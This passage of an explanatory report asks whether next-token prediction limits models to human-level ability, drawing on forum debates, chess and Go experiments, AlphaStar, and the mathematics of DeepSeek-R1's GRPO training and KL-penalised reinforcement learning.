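# Does reinforcement learning remove the human-level ceiling on imitation?

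## What is the supposed human-level ceiling?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their assistants by first training a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding it when it answers a mathematics problem correctly. Some of the resulting systems are better at mathematics and programming than nearly everyone who wrote their training text.

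Many people find this surprising, because the first stage looks like imitation, and an imitator should get no better than whoever it imitates. This supposed limit is called the human-level ceiling. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning removed it. That may be right, but it assumes there was a ceiling, and people often mean different things by the term.

### Prediction, imitation and reward

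Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Process vs. Product* describes the first stage of training. The network starts with random connection strengths, so given the input "The capital of France is", it returns something random, such as "toaster". The training procedure adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more likely and everything else less likely, then repeats this with other inputs trillions of times. A language model trained only this way is called a base model.

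The size of each adjustment depends on the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Suppose that "17 × 24 =" occurs many times in the training text, followed by the right answer, 408, 80% of the time and by 398 the other 20%, and that each answer is a single token. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61, or 0.93. The second model is more likely to give the right answer, but its loss is much higher. If nothing in the earlier text helps to predict which answer comes next, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often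 each answer occurs in the training text.

To sample text from a predictor, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Imitation here means that the result resembles what the original writers would have written. Sampling from the first model in the example produces 398 one time in five, as people did.

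Reinforcement learning works from a reward instead of an example to copy. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the training procedure samples whole attempts at a problem, checks the final result of each, and makes the successful attempts more likely, whatever their steps were. With a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else, the probability of 408 climbs towards 1, however often people write 398. An attempt can run to many pages, because a model can write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write long chains of thought through outcome-based reinforcement learning.

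### Two different ceilings

Some people think the ceiling applies to what goes on inside the model. In their view, predicting human text can require or produce intelligence only up to about the human level. This report calls this view the ceiling on prediction. The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* sets out the reasoning for it before rejecting it (GPT-N stands for a future model in OpenAI's GPT series). The argument is that nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it will not appear in the training text, and a model does not need to know it to predict that text. The same argument applies to proofs that no human can find.

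Other people mean a ceiling on output, which is a supposed limit, set by the people an imitator imitates, on how good the text sampled from it can be.

Either ceiling can hold without the other, as the multiplication example shows. Suppose the tired writers are the ones who put 398, and their tiredness shows in the paragraph before. A model that picks up the signs can get its loss well below 0.50. To do so, it has to account for the right product, the typical slip and the writer's state, which takes more than the writers' own ability. Yet text sampled from the model still contains the wrong answer one time in five, so its output is no better than theirs.

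The cruder model gives 0.8 and 0.2 every time, so a program that always chooses the most likely token, instead of drawing at random, always writes 408. If each writer slips a fifth of the time, the program is more reliable than any of them, although the prediction task required no more than school arithmetic. How far this sort of gain extends beyond careless slips is an empirical question.

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, dxu asked whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human output. habryka strongly predicted that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memory for facts and skill at next-token prediction. On that view, a base model can write worse than a person while doing some things internally that no person can do,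 so the quality of its writing is a poor guide to whether prediction has a human-level ceiling.

### The argument that prediction has no ceiling

Most later discussion of the ceiling on prediction goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the Internet. He then asks whether this task can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text had.

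He argues that it does not, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Somewhere on the Internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write 8,633 in front. A predictor working from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to put probability on 89, which means finding the factors. This is easy with small primes, but nobody has a practical method for primes hundreds of digits long, even though multiplying them is still trivial.

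Hashes are another case where predicting text is harder than producing it. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string, and is designed to be easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can write a line consisting of a hash followed by the original text, because they can choose the text first and then compute its hash. But predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the function.

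Yudkowsky concedes that no GPT will manage this for large primes, so both cases are weak evidence about real systems. They show that a predictor can need more intelligence than the writer, but they give no reason to expect that training will produce it.

His next example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the author only had to write down what happened in an experiment. As a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked, people who could have predicted the results would not have needed to run the experiment. Unlike hashes, results allow partial success. A somewhat better theory of the subject gives a somewhat lower loss, so training can improve the model gradually. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter essay, makes the same argument with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write up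 patients with a new disease that they do not understand, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only record what happens, but a model that predicts such records more and more accurately must at some point contain something like a theory of the disease.

Some of the text does not originate with people. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of published games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict these games better, even though a person typed them in. According to the post, a given network may be unable to learn to play that well. Unlike the other examples, this one also gets past the ceiling on output, since a model that had learned to continue such games would play superhuman chess when sampled. However, it would do so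 only by imitating a superhuman player.

Yudkowsky's last main case is human error. He compares the predictor to an actress who has to work out which mistakes the person she is playing would make. She can perform those mistakes without being equally prone to them. In a more extreme version, someone makes up nonsense words, and a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history gives the right next word a 20% probability. The speaker makes up the word without effort, but predicting it that well would take an intelligence far beyond any that exists, and Yudkowsky says GPTs are not at that level. He adds that people compose much of their text over hours or days, while a model has only a limited number of computing steps for each token.

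He concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human, which he calls a "naked mathematical truth." Because the task is both different and harder, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

### Whether the task is harder than being human

The longest objection came a day later, in a comment by Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher. Kulveit accepts that learning to predict the Internet need not stop at human-level intelligence, but he rejects the comparison with being an actual human. He argues that a human brain works partly to minimise its errors in predicting its own senses, and that with no limit on resources this task is about as general and as difficult as predicting text. He gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle, and whose brain needed a predictive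 model of the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions to do the work. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data at the same level of description on which an AI is a next-token predictor.

If neither task has a maximum difficulty, then difficulty cannot explain how people and GPTs differ. Kulveit attributes the difference to the data, the architecture and above all the limits on resources. Every real predictor has limited resources, and the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to run the same faulty process that the person runs. A predictor that does this ends up thinking rather like the person. Predicting random slips is like predicting lottery numbers, and no system with limited resources would devote much to it. This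 is a reason to doubt that the actress is a good picture of real models, and it weakens Yudkowsky's second conclusion more than his first.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a level of ability, and that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against people who think that a model trained on human text could have no use for abilities that humans lack. He agreed with another commenter that being human is also not enough to solve practically every other task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. He also agreed that the text task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both are solved perfectly. Read this way, the claim is correct and rather modest. Kulveit still called the comparison of difficulty a type error, because a human would fail to do GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level, GPT-4 would fail to do the human task at the human level,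 and neither failure ranks one above the other.

A later comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* probably gives the most defensible version of the argument. The commenter drops the comparison between tasks and asks whether greater ability would still lower the loss of a model that already has roughly human abilities. The scientific results and the case histories indicate that it would, so training still favors greater ability beyond the human level. How far a particular network improves depends on the limits that Kulveit lists. A reviewer in 2024 complained that the post defends only the claim that GPTs have a prediction task, while its title makes a bolder claim about what GPTs are. The reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice because developers no longer stop at prediction.

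Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point about difficulty in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can win a third of the time without breaking it. In a separate comment, Christiano distinguished two ways in which a predictor might be clever. Its most useful thinking might go into working out what a person would say, or it might consist of the predicted human reasoning itself, which works for the model for the same reasons that it works for people. A test would be to compare the model's direct predictions of how a news story turns out with those it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome.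 To the extent that the second method does better, the model owes its ability to the human steps. For models that fall short of perfect prediction, which kind of thinking dominates is an open empirical question.

None of this settles what an imitator can produce. A commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game but on no games played by computers. Titotal argued that it might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, but it would be learning to play human chess and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Yudkowsky could accept this claim about output without changing his claims about prediction.

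Tom Shlomi disputed this, arguing that if the game records name the winner before the moves, one can get superhuman play by starting a new record with the statement that White wins. A small calculation suggests that the gain is real but limited. Suppose that in some position people choose moves A and B equally often, and that White wins 60% of the games after A and 40% after B. Among the games that White won, the proportion with move A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. Starting with the statement that White wins therefore raises the probability of the better move from 50% to 60%. It doesn't help the model find an excellent move that no human ever plays, unless the model extrapolates beyond its data. titotal replied that this is still pattern matching on human games, which seems right for a model that only reproduces the frequencies in those games.

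The exchange over chess does not settle whether imitation put a ceiling on output, or in which kinds of work. If there was no ceiling, reinforcement learning cannot have removed one, and its contribution must be described differently. If there was one, reinforcement learning may get past it, or may only make a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally. The answer may also matter for safety, because some of the reasons for considering imitation a comparatively safe way to build AI may have depended on a human limit. Other reasons may have required only that the system behave in familiar human ways.

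## Can imitation alone outperform the people imitated?

A model can outperform the people it imitates, and chess models trained only to predict human games have done so. The usual reason is that people's mistakes cancel out. A model can also combine what different people know, and a user can ask it to imitate the best people in its data. Each of these has limits, and the measured gains are much smaller than those from reinforcement learning in board games.

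### Averaging out errors

Suppose that in some chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of three other moves 20% of the time. A perfect predictor of these players gives the moves those same probabilities. As in the multiplication example, a program that draws at random from these probabilities does only as well as the players, while one that always takes the most likely move picks the best move every time.

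Programs usually control this choice with a number called the temperature. They raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the best move's 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each 0.2 becomes 0.04, so after rescaling the best move has a probability of 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. At 0.1, its probability is over 99%.

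Suppose instead that the other 60% of players all make the same mistake, perhaps because a capture looks good but loses to a reply few of them notice. Drawing a move at random still finds the best one 40% of the time, but taking the most likely move is now always wrong. Taking the most likely move therefore works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, though most people don't have to be right.

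An average success rate can hide this. Suppose players find the best move 70% of the time in easy positions and 10% of the time in hard ones, where 60% of them make the same mistake. If half of the positions are easy, the players again succeed 40% of the time overall. A model at a very low temperature gets every easy position right and every hard one wrong, so it succeeds 50% of the time. It beats the players overall only because its gain in easy positions, from 70% to 100%, outweighs its drop from 10% to 0% in hard ones.

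Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generalize the argument in *Transcendence*. In their terms, a model transcends the experts who produced its training data if it scores higher on average than the best of them. The score isn't used in training. They first show that the best expert's average score is a ceiling for plain sampling, at temperature 1, if each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect predictor then gives every answer its average probability across the experts, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

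A model trained only to imitate experts outperforms the best of them at a low enough sampling temperature whenever its most likely answers score better overall than that expert does. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a single expert, as long as the errors are random, because the expert then gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

*Entropy Regularization* starts from the same mismatch between matching the data and being right.

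All the demonstrations in that 2026 paper are correct, but adding a term to the imitation loss still makes the model's answers substantially more accurate.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three small language models to predict the text of the games. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300, and the third on players up to 1,500. The models were never given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to write a legal move in five tries.

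At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model capped at 1,000 was therefore rated nearly 500 points above the best players in its data, which gives it an expected score of more than 90% against them under the usual rating formula. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of decisive positions, where the 1,000 model blundered less at low temperature. The researchers took 100 games that it played at low temperature and compared each move with what it would have played at temperature 1. The low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model was still a weak player, but its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%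 at temperature 1.

The model with the 1,500 cap did not exceed a 1,500 rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not diverse enough. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that players' choices varied less as the cap rose from 1,000 to 1,300 to 1,500. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in this way. If so, the stronger players mostly share their remaining mistakes, and a vote among them cannot correct the shared ones.

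This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on three models, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions almost never recur. None of the models clearly exceeded a rating of 1,500, so the limit may also come from how much a small network can learn from the text of moves.

The averaging effect had already appeared in Maia, a family of chess networks that predict the moves of human players at particular ratings. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version plays above the level it was trained on, and compares the 1,100 version to a committee of 1,100-rated players.

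Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, deals with errors that people share. The researchers invented a world of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with a different mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on those paragraphs. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' level.

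Voting fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if those who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 scores 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), so it beats both of them without a change in temperature. This doesn't contradict the negative result in *Transcendence*, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, the model would score 60%, the same as they do.

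Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern in their invented world. They divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. Combining many people's knowledge in this way is probably the main reason an ordinary language model has broader knowledge than any one person.

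Questions that no expert can answer are harder. Suppose one writer knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows who the mayor of that town is. Neither can name the mayor of the composer's birthplace, but a model that has read both might be able to. The researchers tested this with a larger model from Meta, which knew nearly all the individual facts. It had to train on 80,000 examples, each combining facts known to a single expert, before it answered 34% of such questions correctly. Simple guessing strategies got 20%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate step, which split the problem into two questions that somebody in the data could answer, it got more than 60% right.

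So imitation can produce answers that none of the people imitated had, although it did so unreliably in this experiment. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, which might be needed to beat the best mathematicians at a new kind of problem.

### Asking for the best work in the data

Training text often contains signs of quality, such as a player's rating or the name of a journal. A model that has learned to use these signs will write differently when the preceding text suggests a better author. The earlier calculation about games that White won gave only a modest gain, but a rating indicates skill much more directly than a single win does.

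*Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single chess network that takes the players' ratings as an input. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which a higher rating changes the network's choice from a blunder to the best move. With the same weights, the network found the best move in these positions 14.4% of the time when given ratings below 1,200, and 89.4% of the time when given ratings between 1,800 and 1,999. The researchers chose positions that showed an improvement, so the gain in ordinary play must be smaller.

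They also found that simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating being imitated. The researchers then retrained only the final layer to choose the best move. At ratings below 1,200, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held back from training. So while the network imitates a weak player, it still represents much of what that player overlooks, like the actress in Yudkowsky's argument. However, the retraining used moves that the network already chose at its highest rating, so the experiment recovered good play that imitation had hidden but gave no sign of play beyond the strongest people in the data.

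A user could ask Maia-3, a later chess network, to play at a rating that no human has. Litman (2026) explains in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the network represents a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play, and that the formula can be calculated for 4,000 as well as for 2,000. But Litman tested only ratings from 700 to 2,500, which covers most of the network's training range. No human game shows how a player rated 4,000 would move, so the result would depend on how the network extrapolates. The same problem arises if someone asks a language model for a proof by a mathematician better than any who has lived.

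Some methods outperform their demonstrators by adding a goal beyond imitation. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with the goal of exploring unfamiliar situations, and acknowledges that the method's success depends partly on whether seeking novelty suits the task. This is no longer imitation alone, because the added goal plays a role similar to that of an explicit reward in reinforcement learning.

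### Go with and without human games

Games offer the cleanest comparison between the two kinds of training, because researchers can train one network on human games and another by reinforcement learning, then have them play each other.

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. Its move-choosing network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. During a game, AlphaGo combined this network with tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The published ratings are for the whole program, so they don't show how much of its strength came from imitation.

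Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, allows a better comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. They started AlphaGo Zero with random play and gave it only the rules. They also trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves in human games. This network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

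The researchers then trained a larger version for 40 days, over 29 million games against itself. They rated the programs on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time:

| Program | Learned from human games | Used search | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
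| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | No | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison with AlphaGo Zero, because it used the same algorithm and architecture but also learned from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so learning from human games did not limit it to human level once it was also trained with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero still beat it by 89 games to 11. The human games may not account for the whole difference, because Master also used input features designed by people.

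A large part of AlphaGo Zero's learning is imitation of a player better than itself. In each position, a search explores many continuations and produces new move probabilities, which are usually much better than the network's own. The network learns to match those probabilities, using the same kind of log loss that trains a language model to match human text. It also learns to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to copy. The human-trained Go network was probably held back by the quality of the moves it copied, since copying did not stop AlphaGo Zero from improving.

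### StarCraft, where starting from nothing failed

Imitation fell well short of the best human demonstrators in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. They then trained them further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The resulting networks had an average rating of 3,699, which is better than 84% of ranked players but about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the second set of games. One likely reason is that a game involves thousands of actions, so small errors can lead an imitator into situations that its demonstrators never faced.

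After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a large and changing group of other agents, AlphaStar reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. This put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

A smaller experiment shows how much of this depended on human data. On its scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. Reinforcement learning with no human data reached 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitator reached only 1,020. The score rose to 1,400 when the researchers added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalizes the agent more the further its choices move from the imitator's. It rose to 1,540 when they also guided the agent with strategies from human games.

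The difficulty was exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well, so the agent will probably never find out that they are worth having. It can learn from human games that such strategies exist. The experiment used a limited amount of training, so it doesn't prove that starting from nothing could never work, but DeepMind (2019) started every agent in the full system from imitation.

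### What does not carry over to language

Reinforcement learning took both programs far beyond what imitation alone had achieved. It could work without human examples only in Go, and language lacks much of what made that possible.

A computer can simulate Go perfectly using little compute, so AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games without involving a person. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a legal dispute or a medical experiment. Programming is a partial exception, because a computer can run the code that a model writes.

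Go also has a clear winner. Some language tasks come close, such as mathematics problems with known answers, but there is no agreed rule for scoring an essay or a piece of advice. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so it keeps getting a useful mixture of wins and losses. Mathematics problems, however, don't adjust to the model's ability, and a model that never solves a problem gets no sign of which attempts came closest.

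Search contributed a great deal in Go. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by more than 2,000 points, to below that of the 2015 AlphaGo. Search works well in Go because the rules determine the result of each move, and because the network can learn from millions of finished games which positions tend to win. With text, it is easy to add another sentence to a proof but much harder to judge whether a half-finished proof is promising, so language models can't simply use search the way Go programs do. Search isn't essential to beating an imitator, though, since AlphaStar became very strong without it.

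The number of possible actions also matters. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, while AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers. A network that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. If it first imitates human text, it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards, as AlphaStar did after imitating human games.

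## How do outcome rewards and long reasoning change a pretrained predictor?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a base model's successful attempts more likely, so it needs problems the model already solves occasionally. It also leads models to write out many more intermediate steps than most human text contains, which lets them do long calculations they couldn't do all at once. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in enough detail to follow a single training step.

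### One training step

In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, writing out its working and then a final answer. Another program compares the answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is called a verifiable reward. Guo and colleagues added a second reward for putting the working and the answer between the right markers, but neither reward depended on whether the working made sense.

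The training procedure then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

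Finally, the procedure changes the model's connection strengths in the direction

(1/16) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q),

where q is the problem, oᵢ is the text of attempt i, and π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives to that text. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which here is the change in the connections that raises the log probability fastest. Since the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, a positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the attempt and a negative one lowers it.

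This is close to imitation, because the first stage of training would also use the gradient of log π(oᵢ | q) if attempt i were a page of human text. The model imitates its own correct attempts, with a weight of 1.73 in the example, and moves away from its wrong ones with a weight of 0.58. Unlike in the first stage, a check on the result determines which texts the model imitates.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any mistake the model later corrected. This is crude, but steps that usually lead to a right answer appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so over many attempts training makes them more likely. A lucky guess also earns the full reward. DeepSeek's training problems included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The problems included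 no mathematical proofs, because DeepSeek had no reliable way to check them.

The actual procedure needs a refinement, because DeepSeek sampled 8,192 attempts at once and then made 16 updates with them. By the last update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), maximizes the group's average of

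min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × KL penalty.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once a correct attempt has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. When ρᵢ is 1, the gradient of the first term is the simpler expression given above. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from a reference model, which is initially the base model.

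An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Guo and colleagues argue in the supplement to their paper that this is hard for long attempts, because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the beginning. Comparing an attempt with the group average makes the second network unnecessary.

### The need for a first success

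Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, so about 28% of groups contain a correct attempt, which is enough to learn from. With a success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a correct attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If every problem had been that hard, the entire run would have produced about five correct answers.

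DeepSeek may have run into something like this in its early experiments, when it tried the same kind of training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither model improved much on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model, as one would expect if a weak model rarely produces anything worth reinforcing.

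A model can learn to solve a problem that it almost never solves at first, because training on other problems changes the same network. Suppose a hard problem takes six steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Suppose the training set also contains easier problems that each need only one of these steps. The model solves those 10% of the time, so 81% of groups contain a success. If practice on them raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the hard problem's success rate becomes 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Then 22% of groups contain a correct attempt at the hard problem, so the model can learn from it directly.

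The example assumes that a step learned on one problem carries over fully to another, which won't always happen with real problems. DeepSeek's results fit the general pattern. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, DeepSeek-R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest levels, and its accuracy on the hardest level rose more slowly, from about 55% to 90%. But this is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the model could already solve more than half of the hardest problems when training began and may have improved just by practicing on problems of similar difficulty.

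### The best possible result under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what a model would look like if training with a KL penalty succeeded perfectly. Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability for an attempt x, π(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

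where KL(π, π₀) is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over attempts sampled from the trained model. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log π₀(x) + β log Z.

Put this in place of the reward in the quantity to maximize. The two terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

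β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first part doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is largest when KL(π, π\*) is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*. So the ideal trained model is the base model with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a similar short proof.

Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each attempt, and π\* is the updated belief. On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty conditions the base model on success. Without the penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. The penalty prevents it because the ideal model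 then keeps some of the base model's variety.

A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones makes the formula easy to apply. With β = 0.2, the factor for a correct attempt is exp(5), or about 148, and the factor for a wrong one is 1. If the base model succeeds 2% of the time, the ideal trained model succeeds with a probability of

(0.02 × 148) / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98 × 1),

which is about 75%. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger and pushes this towards 100%. In the limit, the ideal model produces exactly what one would get by sampling from the base model and throwing away every wrong attempt.

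The formula multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative frequencies. If the base model produces an ordinary solution a thousand times as often as an elegant one, the ideal trained model does too.

### Why "some probability" is a weak limit in theory

For the ideal model, reinforcement learning can only bring out answers to which the base model already gives some probability. This excludes almost nothing, because a language model's output formula gives every possible token a probability above zero. Every text therefore has some probability too, including proofs that nobody has found.

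The KL penalty doesn't restrict the ideal model much either. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001, which makes the factor for a correct attempt exp(1,000), or about 10⁴³⁴. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of writing one particular 80-token answer. If that answer were the only correct one, the ideal model under DeepSeek's penalty would still produce it practically every time.

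DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Each replacement allows another full reweighting. With β = 0.2, one round of ideal training would raise a success rate of one in a million to only about 0.015%. A second round would raise it to 2%, and a third to 77%.

In practice the limit is severe, because training can learn only from attempts the model produces. Nobody can sample 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts, or even the millions that may be needed for each problem with a one-in-a-million success rate. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and here the approximation fails. A model with a 2% success rate and one with a one-in-a-million success rate may have the same ideal end point, but training may get much closer to it with the first model.

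The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much a real model will change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Real training can also improve a model on problems where it has never sampled a correct answer, if skills carry over from easier problems. Whether the resulting abilities count as new is a separate dispute.

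### What writing out the working makes possible

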